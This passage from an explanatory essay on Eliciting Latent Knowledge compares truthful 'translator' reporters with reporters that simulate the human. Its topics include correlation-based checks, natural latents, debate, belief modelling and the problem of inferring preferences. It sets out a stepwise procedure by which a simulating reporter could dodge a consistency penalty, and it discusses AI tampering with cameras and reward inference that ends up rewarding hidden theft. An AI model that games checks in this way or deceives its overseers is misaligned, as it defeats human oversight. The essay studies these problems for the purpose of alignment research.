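The facts may also be correlated. Christiano and colleagues point out that the vault may have enough resources to stop the robber or to tamper, but not both. In that case the translator's answers have a correlation of about −0.1, while the simulator's is still about −0.32. They add that the simulator's correlation will always be more negative than the translator's when the predictor predicts more safe-looking videos than people do, but there are exceptions. If X made the vault do exactly one of the two, with equal probability, the translator's correlation would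 be −1 and the simulator's −0.99. A penalty on negative correlation would then slightly favour the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues hoped that such checks would make simulation computationally demanding. An ordinary simulator treats each scene separately and gives the answer a person would find most convincing there. If training compares answers across randomly chosen scenes, the reporter has to make its answer fit the others without knowing which scenes they concern. They compare this to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier questioning powerful but untrustworthy provers. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question, but two provers who can't communicate must give replies that fit together without either knowing what the other was asked. This lets the verifier check a much broader class of claims. Similarly, telling the truth might become the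 least computationally demanding way for a reporter to stay consistent.

### How a reporter can pass the check

A reporter can also simulate a human and then correct for the telltale correlations. Christiano and colleagues sketch the procedure:

1. Start with the simulator's probabilities for the scene.
2. Find a feature X of the scene and two other facts, Y and Z, that simulation would make strongly correlated given X.
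3. Work out whether the correlation would be positive or negative.
4. Shift the probabilities of Y and Z to push the correlation the other way, while keeping the same predictions about observations.
5. Repeat this for enough sets of facts to bring the penalty down.

In the example, the reporter can make the two events look independent just by reporting both together more often. Suppose that, over the scenes with X, it reports tampering in 29%, a safe diamond in 29%, and both in 8.4%. Together, the two events still account for a safe-looking video in 49.5% of those scenes. But when the video looks safe, this reporter gives the diamond a 58% chance of being there. The predictor gives it 2% and the uncorrected simulator 50%, so the correction has made the answer worse.

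This reporter may score better than the translator, because it can overshoot and produce correlations opposite to the ones that count as suspicious. Ideally the translator would get the lowest possible penalty, but that is hard to arrange when the human's model contains systematic errors. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this problem is fatal to the approach.

The correction must also take little computation, or a penalty on computation would exclude it. Most of the steps depend only on the human's model, so they add a negligible amount of computation compared with running a very large predictor. Step 3 is the exception because finding out which way people are wrong seems to require running the predictor on several scenes that have X.

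A model of intermediate size removes this burden. Suppose the human's model has size N, the predictor has size 10¹² × N, and a model of size 2N is somewhat better than the human's. Where the intermediate model disagrees with the human's, the human's is probably wrong, and the direction of the disagreement is all the reporter needs. The reporter therefore needs only slightly more information about cameras than the people who designed the check had, rather than all the information in the predictor. Running the intermediate model a thousand times takes about as much compute as running a model of size 2,000N once, and a model of that size is two billionths the size of the predictor.

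Christiano and colleagues suspect that some strategy of this kind always exists. They argue that if none did, consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, but people normally also need a preference for simple explanations to choose between consistent stories. They call this argument far from conclusive, and think some check might still give the translator a large computational advantage.

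Christiano remarked in 2021 that requiring the answers to satisfy conditional independence might rule out HumanAnswer, the formula for the simulator's answers. In the example, this would require tampering and a successful defence to be independent given X. The human's model implies this, and the simulator's pooled answers violate it. But Christiano judged the instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer scores best, to be about as simple as HumanAnswer. If independence becomes part of the score, that policy will give answers that satisfy it, much as the reporter with the 29% figures does. The translator also fails the requirement whenever people wrongly think the events are independent.

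### When the human and the AI expect the same observations

The ratio u/q equals 1 when the person and the predictor give a safe-looking video the same probability, and then the simulator's correlation disappears. This holds for other patterns too. Let P(ω) be the probability that the human's model gives to observation ω, and P′(ω) the probability that the AI's model gives to it. If the two are equal for every ω, the simulator's pooled answers are

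Σ P′(ω) P(s | ω) = Σ P(ω) P(s | ω) = P(s)

where the sums run over all observations. The result is the distribution the human expected before seeing anything. No check that compares pooled answers with the human's expectations can then expose the simulator.

The same check can penalize the translator. Suppose the person gives tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance each, while the predictor has learned that the vault never stops the robber and that tampering occurs in 1.99% of scenes. The person's and the predictor's probabilities both imply a safe-looking video in 1.99% of scenes. The simulator reports 1% for each event, matching the person's expectations. The translator correctly reports 1.99% for tampering and zero for a successful defence, which looks less plausible to the person. Correlations therefore expose a simulator only if people and the AI disagree about observations by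 enough to measure.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to a pair of observables but may explain them with entirely different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. If Alice is a person and Bob an AI, the question is when a human concept is certain to be recoverable from the AI's model.

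The answer uses two conditions. A latent variable satisfies *mediation* if the two observables are independent given its value, and *redundancy* if either observable alone determines its value. A latent variable that meets both conditions is *natural*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. One can estimate it from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help predict the details of the other.

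Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if both agents' latent variables satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee exactly when hers is natural. Intuitively, any variable that mediates between two observables must contain all the information they share. A redundant variable is part of that shared information, so every mediator determines it. For the converse, Bob could use the first observable, V₁, as his latent variable, because once V₁ is known, the second observable, V₂, adds no information about it. He could also use V₂. If Alice's latent variable is a function of every latent variable Bob might choose, it must be a function of V₁ alone and also of V₂ alone, so it is redundant.

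*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes how a researcher might apply this to a neural network. Suppose Alice models some numbers as rolls of a biased die, and a network has learned to predict the same numbers in some complicated way. If the researcher finds activations that mediate between the first hundred rolls and the next hundred, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias. If the researcher can also estimate the activations from either set of rolls, they encode approximately nothing else about the rolls. The researcher learns this without comparing the network's variables with Alice's one by one.

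We can apply the theorem to the vault by adding a second camera and letting V₁ and V₂ be the two pictures. When nobody tampers with anything, each picture shows a diamond exactly when there is one. The diamond's presence, D, is then natural, and any AI model that explains why the two pictures agree must determine D.

But anyone, including the human, can read a redundant variable off a single picture, so the simulator's answer is correct and matches the translator's. When the conditions hold exactly and the human reads the pictures correctly, the theorem therefore guarantees a translation that gives the same answers as the simulator.

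### What the guarantee covers when the human is fooled

Now suppose one trick can make both cameras show a diamond when the real one is gone. Let T = 1 when the robber uses it. Both pictures then show a diamond when D or T is 1. D is no longer redundant, because you can't tell from either picture whether the diamond is real. The variable that satisfies both conditions is "D or T", which is what the cameras show.

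The theorem still applies if the human has never considered such a trick, because D_H is then the only cause of both pictures in the human's model, which makes it natural. Suppose the diamond is there 90% of the time and the trick is in use 1% of the time, independently, so that the cameras show a diamond 90.1% of the time. A human who has watched the cameras for long enough will expect the same 90.1%, so the two models agree about the observables. The theorem then guarantees that D_H is a function of the AI's latent variables, in this case "D or T". This is the same map that passed the intervention tests by treating a screen as a diamond, and under it D_H has the value "diamond present" during every hidden theft.

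If the human does allow for a misleading camera, D_H is not exactly redundant, so the exact theorem gives no guarantee about it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, in which the conditions may fail slightly and Alice's variable need only have low entropy given Bob's. Entropy here is the average remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. With the human's figures of 90% for the diamond and 1% for a camera trick, about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond remain after seeing one picture. The mediation error is about 0.008 bits. D_H is therefore very nearly natural, but an error this small is compatible with being wrong in every hidden theft, because hidden thefts make up only 0.1% of the scenes the human expects.

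Approximation is also unavoidable. According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, which uses the example of two cameras in one room, one percent of noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects mediation and redundancy to two older definitions of common information, Wyner's and Gács and Körner's. The two definitions agree only in special cases, so for most pairs of variables nothing satisfies both mediation and redundancy exactly.

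Finally, the theorem doesn't apply when the human and the AI disagree about the observables, as in the example with X, where one expects a safe-looking video 2% of the time and the other 50%. So the guarantee doesn't hold in some cases where the human is fooled, and in others it holds but applies to the diamond's appearance.

### Choosing other observables

The theorem doesn't require the observables to be camera pictures. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* pointed out that an AI can learn from things humans can't. The reply was that the agents need to agree only about some parts of the world, even if they learned from different sources and disagree about everything else. Another commenter worried that this resembles the familiar problems of deception and wireheading, in which an AI tampers with the signal meant to measure its success.

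The freedom to choose the variables could help with the vault. Let V₁ be the result of weighing the object on the pedestal, and V₂ the result of a jeweller's test. A screen in front of the camera affects neither. If a real diamond passes both tests and nothing else passes either, the diamond's presence is natural over this pair. If an AI's latent variables mediate between the two results, they must then determine whether the diamond is there, even on days when nobody weighs or tests anything. In this case, the theorem does pick out the translator's variable. The simulator, which has only the video, would still be fooled by the screen.

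This requires the AI to model the inspections, which a predictor trained only on video may not do. The robber must also be unable to fool the inspections, since a fake good enough to pass both would make "passes inspection" the natural variable. The theorem shows only that a suitable function of the AI's latent variables exists. To find it, people would need inspection results from scenes in which the camera was misleading, since the two maps perform equally well in all other scenes.

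A further difficulty arises once the AI learns about a theft. A reader of the 2025 paper suggested that the human and the AI could start with the same expectations about some future observables. The AI would then gather evidence, and the human would read the variable of interest off the AI's updated model. One of the paper's authors agreed, but warned that the theorems aren't robust when the agents agree only approximately, and expected such updates to run into that problem.

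*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample. A channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, so its natural latent is the million-bit message. The other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, so its natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would turn one agent's predictions into the other's, yet their latents differ by a million bits.

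The vault example requires even less evidence. A person who has seen the picture thinks the chance of a hidden theft is about one in 900, while the AI knows that the theft happened. They expect opposite results from the weighing and the jeweller's test, even though their predictions are only about 10 bits apart.

One of several repairs the post considers is to choose a particular latent, built by redrawing each observable at random given the others. In the channel example, the two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. A later addition proves a general bound for this construction, which the post calls mediocre because the bound grows with the number of observables. Some commenters doubted that a repair was needed, since a small amount of evidence can rightly change which concepts someone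 uses.

A version also exists for Solomonoff inductors, idealized reasoners that consider every computable hypothesis and favour those with short programs. In this version, a difference between the agents' priors only adds to the error. *A Solomonoff inductor walks into a bar* notes that most sets of data still have no natural latent, because one requires any information that two items share to be present in all of them. If the items are camera pictures, a natural latent can't capture a fact that the pictures don't contain.

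## The view that the human's errors can be corrected or modelled

A reporter that simulates people does harm only where those people are wrong. One could therefore accept the simulator and deal with the errors, perhaps by informing people better, so that the judgement the reporter copies is more often right, or by working out what they believed when they judged and correcting for it.

### Better-informed people

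The simplest improvement is to add sensors. If the small vault has a scale under the pedestal, and the camera shows a diamond but the scale registers nothing, a person would conclude that something is wrong, and a reporter that simulates the person would report that. The reporter then fails only when someone fools both the camera and the scale. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want safety to depend on people staying ahead of a powerful search. AI systems could design better sensors, but if a sensor relies on physics that people don't understand, they have to ask an AI what its readings mean, and the original problem was how to get a truthful answer from an AI.

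In another of ARC's strategies, the labels come from a trusted person who operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching the video. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator considers three of them and exploits one. An observer who thinks of three others finds no sign of those and answers that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this label wrong, while the translator gets it right.

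The reporter could instead simulate someone who checks for all hundred tricks. Its answers would match the operator's labels except where the predictor had missed the trick, and the translator would fail in those cases too. A stronger AI might later corrupt the camera's memory using a property of transistors that no person knows about, and this reporter would answer that the camera works.

The next strategy is to have AI systems do science and teach people what they find, so that an operator can label tricks that nobody would have understood before. To keep the AI systems honest, people might use *debate*, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, or split hard questions into parts small enough to check. Christiano and colleagues grant that all of this works, but their counterexample is that it may take too much computation. They want a method that takes only slightly more than training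 the AI without safeguards, and science may be a less efficient way to learn than gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The predictor would then use information that people couldn't learn within the computation limit. A reporter that simulates the best-informed person possible within that limit would fit all the labels but miss any tampering that relies on that information.

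### How well assistance works

ARC's assumption that assistance works is optimistic. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when people train AI agents to do research, the remaining mistakes are concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so having one check another may not help much.

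Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested two simple kinds of assistance. In the main experiment, they gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Everyone saw answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and could check them online. Half also got research questions from the same model to guide their checking. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

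In a preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, the model alone got 75% of questions right, and people who could talk to it got 69%. People who also read its arguments for both answers got 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had beaten both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't consult the model, and their accuracy fell with each further exchange. They may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy raises scores, but people can't use it to catch a model's mistakes on questions they are less able to answer than the model is. Recchia and colleagues stress that their negative results apply only to simple protocols and not, for example, to debates with several rounds.

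A debate could also be designed to tolerate some human errors without anyone knowing where they are. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that the judge answers at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, say one in a thousand. One debater, Alice, defends a claim. The other, Bob, may replace the judge's answers with his own on up to that fraction of all possible questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives any such set of errors.

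It is hard to say which questions the fraction refers to. A judge who errs on one everyday question in a thousand may err on every question about hidden tampering, and a debate about the vault might consist entirely of such questions. The protocol can also be too strict. A commenter pointed out that the questions relevant to any one claim may be such a small share of all questions that Bob can rewrite every answer Alice needs. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure the error rate without knowing the right answers. The reply was that a larger team of experts could recheck a sample, or that one could raise the assumed rate until the debates stopped being useful and then lower it a little. The second method finds roughly the highest error rate one can assume while keeping the debates useful, but it doesn't measure the actual rate.

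### Letting people adopt the best model

If gradient descent learns more efficiently than science does, people could try to use it to improve their own model of the world. This is the idea behind *imitative generalization*, which works roughly as follows:

1. Consider the possible changes to the human's Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts a person, with AI help, would make after adopting a given change.
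3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts.

People then use the improved net to operate the vault and label the results. If the search works, they learn about the transistors without losing their concept of a diamond, and they can use their labels to detect a reporter that simulates anyone less well informed.

ARC's counterexample is that the net with the best forecasts may not represent diamonds or robbers. It might represent only the states of tiny regions of space and the rules for how they change. People could use it to forecast the video perfectly but couldn't label anything except the video.

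Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code running in front of us, we might find out within a few years which parts of it correspond to everyday objects. The right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. They don't want to rely on that, though, without a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any net they might receive. Someone has to map an unfamiliar model onto human concepts, so the search for the translator starts again. (Whether a correct map always exists is a separate question.)

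### Working back from a mistaken judgement

The second strategy leaves people's errors in place and models them. In an early experiment, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding the ball, so people approved. If we know they thought the hand had grasped the ball, we can infer from their approval that they want it grasped.

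*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea mathematically. Lang's earlier work with Foote and colleagues represented a person's beliefs as probabilities over complete histories. The newer paper uses *features*, such as "the diamond is in the vault", which can be present to different degrees. The true strength of feature i in history s is λᵢ(s), and the strength the person believes it has after observing o is εᵢ(o). Lang and Forré call λ the person's *ontology*. The person may be unable to work out its values, for example when the feature is whether a long proof is correct.

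If the person assigns the value rᵢ to each unit of feature i, the true value of a history and the person's judgement of an observation are

G(s) = Σᵢ λᵢ(s) rᵢ

J(o) = Σᵢ εᵢ(o) rᵢ

Suppose for now that we know λ, ε and J. We can then look for values r that explain the judgements and use them to calculate G.

Suppose the vault has two features, diamond and tampering, which the person values at 10 and −4. We don't know these values and have to infer them from judgements of three scenes.

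| Scene | True diamond, tampering | Believed diamond, tampering | Judgement | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe diamond | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Screen half up, diamond visible | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Hidden theft | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 10 | −4 |

The person judged the hidden theft to be as good as a safe diamond. If we know that they believed the diamond was there, this judgement only confirms that a diamond is worth 10. The half-raised screen then gives 10 + r₂ = 6, so tampering is worth −4. The true features of the hidden theft are 0 (no diamond) and 1 (tampering), so we can correct its value to −4.

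Without the second scene, we can't determine r₂. The person never believes that tampering has occurred, so r₂ doesn't affect any judgement. A value of −4 fits, but so does +100, which would make a hidden theft far better than a safe diamond. Knowing exactly how the person was fooled doesn't help. Lang and Forré have a similar example in which a reviewer overlooks a security flaw in some code. The feedback is compatible with rewarding such flaws until the reviewer judges one more piece of code in which the flaw is noticeable.

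As in Lang's earlier work, the *ambiguity* is what the feedback leaves undetermined, which here means the differences between G and every other value function that would have produced the same judgements. It vanishes when any change to r that leaves all the judgements the same also leaves the value of every history the same. If we know nothing about r in advance, this is equivalent to the following condition:

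For every history s, λ(s) is a weighted sum of the beliefs ε(o), with weights of either sign.

In the table, the hidden theft's true features (0, 1) equal the beliefs about the second scene minus those about the first. People therefore have to notice some cases of tampering, but not all of them. Prior knowledge can also fill a gap: if we knew that the person disliked tampering exactly as much as they liked diamonds, the first scene would be enough.

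### Simulating people inside the AI's own features

Nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about. Lang and Forré therefore suggest using an AI's internal features instead. Let λ̂(s) be the AI's representation of the history, and ε̂(o) a representation, in the same features, of what a person would believe after observing o. A *linear ontology translation* Ψ is a linear map that turns the AI's features into the human's:

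Ψ(λ̂(s)) = λ(s)

Ψ also has to respect beliefs, so that Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o). If Ψ exists, even if nobody finds it, some set of values r̂ for the AI's features gives both the human's judgements and the true values. If the AI's version also has no ambiguity, any r̂ that fits the judgements gives the true values.

For example, suppose the AI's two features are the sum and the difference of diamond and tampering. Then the beliefs in the table's first scene become (1, 1) and those in the second become (2, 0). The judgements give r̂₁ + r̂₂ = 10 and 2r̂₁ = 6, so r̂ = (3, 7). In these features the hidden theft is (1, −1), so its value is 3 − 7 = −4, as before, and we can calculate this without knowing which combination of features means "diamond".

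This uses a simulation of the human to interpret the feedback and the AI's own knowledge to evaluate plans. Lang and Forré have some hope that Ψ exists because of research on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features that people can often interpret. They consider ε̂ the weakest part of the proposal. One could get it by prompting the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of the AI. But an AI may imitate a person in what it writes while its internal features still represent the truth. The calculation would then treat the hidden theft as tampering that the person had noticed and rated at 10, and the method would reward tampering. The problem is smaller if the relevant facts are missing from the observation, because an AI reading the same observation is no better placed than the person to infer them. Lang and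 Forré didn't test any of these versions.

Their framework also makes it possible to compare other methods by the beliefs that each attributes to people.

| Method | What people judge | Beliefs attributed to them | When the ambiguity vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | Any history, with AI help | The true features, correctly | Always |
| Easy-to-hard generalization | Only histories they understand | The true features, correctly | When weighted sums of these histories' features give those of every other history |
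| Ordinary human feedback | Anything | The true features, often wrongly | No guarantee, since the method learns J instead of G |
| Belief modelling | Anything | Simulated human beliefs | When weighted sums of the simulated beliefs give the features of every history |

Amplified oversight does best here because it makes the strongest assumption. Lang and Forré suggest that people might understand every history if they had access to Ψ, but people with that access would already have a translator. Easy-to-hard generalization assumes much less, and its condition can fail in the case that matters. Suppose the AI has a third feature for whether the people watching believe the diamond is safe. This feature equals the first in every history they understand, so their judgements are consistent with assigning the 10 points to either the diamond or the belief. A hidden theft would be worth −4 in the first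 case and 6 in the second.

Belief modelling has this problem too, because people who think the diamond is safe also think their belief is correct. One remedy might be to have them judge stories in which someone else is fooled, such as one in which guards are satisfied by a picture of the diamond while the real one is in a robber's pack. That separates the two features, provided the AI represents the story the same way as a real theft.

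### Telling errors from preferences

All of this assumes we know the person's beliefs. The main objection is that we can't learn them from behaviour, because a mistaken belief and one preference can produce the same behaviour as a correct belief and a different preference.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) illustrates this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite preferences. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and be going by his confidence.

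They describe a person by a *reward function* R, for what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. We observe only the resulting policy π = p(R), the person's behaviour in every situation. However much behaviour we observe, any reward function fits any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output π.

One might expect simplicity to settle the matter, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. Any planner and reward function that fit must together contain enough information to produce π, so they can't be much simpler than π itself. Several absurd pairs come close to this limit:

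- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing whatever the person in fact does;
- a planner that always picks the worst option, with a penalty for doing whatever the person in fact does.

A sensible account of human biases is probably more complicated. It would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account is more complicated, but they don't prove it. They prove that reversing both the reward and the planner's response to it gives a pair of about the same complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish what people want from its opposite. Penalizing computation time doesn't help either.

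The same reversal is possible in Lang and Forré's equations, where changing the sign of every ε and every r leaves each judgement J the same but reverses the true values. In the vault example, this would describe someone who dislikes diamonds and gets every belief backwards. The objection also applies to questions of fact. As in the intervention tests, a false belief about diamonds can be mistaken for a true belief about "diamond or screen".

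We might be able to find out what Alice wants by looking inside her head. If she ran on code with a variable for the odds based on her cards, we could check whether she used it. But we would have to know that the variable meant what its name suggested, and with a brain we would first have to find the variables. Finding and interpreting them is another mapping problem, like the one between the AI's model and the human's.

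Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the task can be done. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. If researchers could state these *normative assumptions* and build them into an AI, it might infer the rest from data. In the vault example, researchers could rule out the person who gets everything backwards just by assuming that people who see a normal picture usually believe it.

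### How much of the belief model has to be right

Lang and Forré reply that the belief model needn't be exactly right. It only has to *cover* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce both the judgements and the true values, whatever values the person might have. If it also leaves no ambiguity, it gives the right answer.

Small mistakes about beliefs may also be tolerable, although the theorem doesn't cover them. Suppose the screen in the second scene is hard to see, and we think the person's belief in tampering had a strength of 0.2 when it was really 0.1. Their judgement is 10 − 0.4 = 9.6, so we infer that tampering is worth −0.4/0.2 = −2 instead of −4. A hidden theft still scores far below a safe diamond, so a search for good plans would still find ones that guard the diamond. The error becomes dangerous when we greatly overestimate what people notice. If we thought they had noticed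 the hidden theft, we would conclude from their approval that tampering was worth 10.

A broader model is more likely to include the true one, but it can leave more ambiguity. Suppose the AI has separate features for familiar and unfamiliar tampering, which Ψ adds together to get the human's single feature. The human's model has no ambiguity, since people sometimes notice the familiar kind. But they never notice the unfamiliar kind, so the simulated beliefs never include it, and the feedback doesn't determine its value. A search could then choose the tricks that people don't know about.

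Prior knowledge could again fill the gap. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person watches from the side as a hand presses a button on a small grid, so they can't always tell where the hand is. Their feedback determines their values, but only if we assume they don't care which way round the grid is. The corresponding assumption for the vault is that people dislike both kinds of tampering equally. To build that in, we would have to know which of the AI's features represent tampering, which is part of the translation the method was meant to do without.

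## Whether a correct translation exists

The methods described so far assume that there is a right way to map the AI's states onto the human's, and that the difficulty is getting a reporter to learn it. In the small vault, a right map exists because D and D_H are both defined to stand for the diamond's presence. Nobody writes such definitions for a trained network, so something else has to make one map right and another wrong.

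### Correspondence through reality

Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that the human's model and the AI's model both predict well, presumably because the parts of each correspond to things in the world. The translator combines these two correspondences, going from the AI's model to reality and then from reality to the human's model. For example, D matches D_H because both correspond to the same stone. Christiano and colleagues add that they can't specify these correspondences precisely or say why we should expect them to exist.

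Christiano had sketched the idea earlier in 2021. If S* is the set of possible histories of the real world, and Δ(S) means a probability distribution over S, the two maps take different routes:

simulator: S′ → Ω → Δ(S)

translator: S′ → Δ(S*) → Δ(S)

The simulator maps the AI's model to the human's through the observation, losing whatever the observation doesn't show, while the translator goes through the world that both models describe. Christiano didn't see how to turn this into an algorithm.

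In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski raises a difficulty with S*. Any formal version of it has to specify what kind of thing reality consists of, so the account of meaning depends on a guess. Demski would rather start with two ordinary agents, Alice and Bob. Alice can judge Bob's beliefs only by comparing them with her own, so if she is mistaken about the world, she may be mistaken about which of his beliefs are true.

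Demski then proposes a third model that covers both the world and the predictor's computation. If Q is its probability distribution and z is the record of what the predictor computed, the translated answer to a question X is Q(X | z). Once we have Q, there is a fact about what a unit in the predictor indicates. Suppose that under Q, the chance of a theft is 10%, and a certain unit is active in 95% of thefts and 1% of other scenes. When the unit is active, the chance of a theft is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.009), or about 91%.

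But Q has to cover worlds containing things people have no concepts for, and specify which human statements are true in them. Demski concedes that this requires solving a translation problem first. People's own beliefs could serve as Q, but then the method amounts to asking people to study the predictor and work out what they can.

### Truth under an interpretation is cheap

A different objection comes from logic and applies even to a reporter that doesn't simulate anyone. In logic, an interpretation assigns an object to each name in a language and a set of objects to each predicate. A set of sentences usually has many interpretations that make every sentence in it true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees at least one such interpretation for every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic.

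In this case, the sentences are the human answers, and the objects are whatever the predictor contains. Training searches for an interpretation that makes the answers true. Someone learning to translate between two human languages can use pairs of matching texts, so both languages constrain the translation. Here only the human answers constrain it, because nothing in the predictor corrects a wrong interpretation.

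The small vault has this problem when all the training scenes lack a screen. A map for D_H then has to equal D when T = 0, but its values in the two states with a screen are free, so four maps fit:

| Map for D_H | Screen, no diamond | Screen, diamond behind it |
|---|---|---|
| D | gone | present |
| D or T | present | present |
| D and not T | gone | gone |
| exactly one of D and T | present | gone |

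The top row is the translator, and "D or T" gives the simulator's most probable answer. The other two maps are also wrong, though they aren't simulators. With five kinds of tampering, all absent from training, 62 states are unseen and 2⁶² maps (about 4.6 × 10¹⁸) fit the training data.

In the extreme case, a reporter could predict the human's answer and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes this answer true. It would correctly report what the state means under that interpretation, but it would give the same answers as a simulator of the human. (Maps powerful enough to invent variables, discussed in the section on limits, can do something similar.) Requiring one interpretation for all scenes would make this much harder. More data and a preference for simple interpretations would also help, because few things in the world have exactly the same structure. More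 than one interpretation may still fit, though, just as an unlabelled model of the solar system could pass for a model of an atom. And if the human answers contain errors, a wrong interpretation can fit them better than the right one.

One remedy is to look at the history of the predictor's concepts. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and other speakers picked it up from them. Researchers could similarly follow a network through training, record when each feature appears and what data it responds to, and train the reporter on experts' interpretations of these records. The reporter might learn the experts' mistakes, but this training would at least encourage it to use the predictor's structure.

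This remedy is meant to report what the predictor represents, whether or not it is true. If the predictor wrongly predicts that the vault will stop a robber, a correct translation is "the diamond will be safe." Finding the truth in such cases would require something more like automated science.

Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list signs of it. For example, the question should be about a definite thing in the world whose effects people roughly understand. A feature of the predictor's computation should be robustly correlated with that thing, and the correlation should be part of the reason the predictor does well. These signs count against "exactly one of D and T", which doesn't help predict the picture, but not against "D or T" as a feature, since it determines the picture. To reject that map, one has to insist that the question was about the diamond.

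### Questions with a definite answer

Christiano and colleagues also limit what they ask of a translation. In *narrow elicitation*, it only has to answer questions that already mean something to people and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening. They use several borderline cases to explain this limit.

Suppose an AI models the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects, and someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. The AI should answer yes if nothing has happened to the chair and no if somebody has replaced it with a lookalike. The right answer depends on why the chair looks the same, and the AI's model can agree with the human's about that even though only the human's contains chairs.

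Suppose people attribute flu to miasma, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern of illness that people explain by miasma. It should not say this if someone poisoned the guests. A translation can therefore be better or worse even when the human concept is badly mistaken, although Christiano and colleagues consider miasma too vague to test any method.

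*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that it may be impossible to solve the problem for the easy questions alone. Suppose a method turns a set of labelled cases into a *conservative* reporter, which may wrongly answer no but never wrongly answers yes. Suppose also that this reporter always settles at least one case that people couldn't label. We could then add that case to the labels, run the method again, and continue indefinitely. In the limit, the reporter would answer every question, including those that depend on people's values. But the original labels covered only factual questions, so *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks where the information about values could have come from.

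A commenter replied that the true answer doesn't have to be defined for every case, so a reporter could settle the clear cases and then have nothing left to add. The response was that, although there was no formal proof of impossibility, rejecting the argument would mean denying one of its steps, and none was easy to deny. The weakest step seems to be the inference from always making progress to eventually answering everything. For example, a process that settles a quarter of all cases, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, and so on, always makes progress but never settles more than half.

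### Why a map is consistent

If a correct translation depends on the predictor's structure, one could try to examine that structure directly. People expect dropped objects to fall, and expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11. Both the translator and the simulator can give answers that meet these expectations. The translator does so by exposing matching relationships in the predictor. The simulator can do so because it searches for a story in which the expectations hold, and because the observations have the correlations that people expect.

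Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest training the reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and penalizing the wrong kind of reason. They think of a reason as a way to verify that the answers will probably be consistent. The most basic reason is "just because", which means running everything on many inputs and checking that the answers are consistent. A better one might be that one neuron represents the diamond's presence at 10 minutes, another represents it at 11 minutes, and a large weight connects them. In 2021 this was probably the approach they were most excited about, though they called it vague.

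One option is to prefer short reasons for the reporter's consistency, in the hope that the simulator's reason will be longer because it has to explain both the correlations in the observations and how the search turns them into consistent answers. Another is to prefer reasons that depend on the predictor and not on the reporter. This could be hard to cheat, because if a reporter finds a clever way to look consistent, the reason will be the reporter's own reasoning about what the training process requires.

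The most principled version compares probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that the human and the predictor are reasoning about the same reality and that the reporter matches up the right parts of their models. Then

odds of H after seeing the reason = odds of H before × P(reason | H) / P(reason | random reporter)

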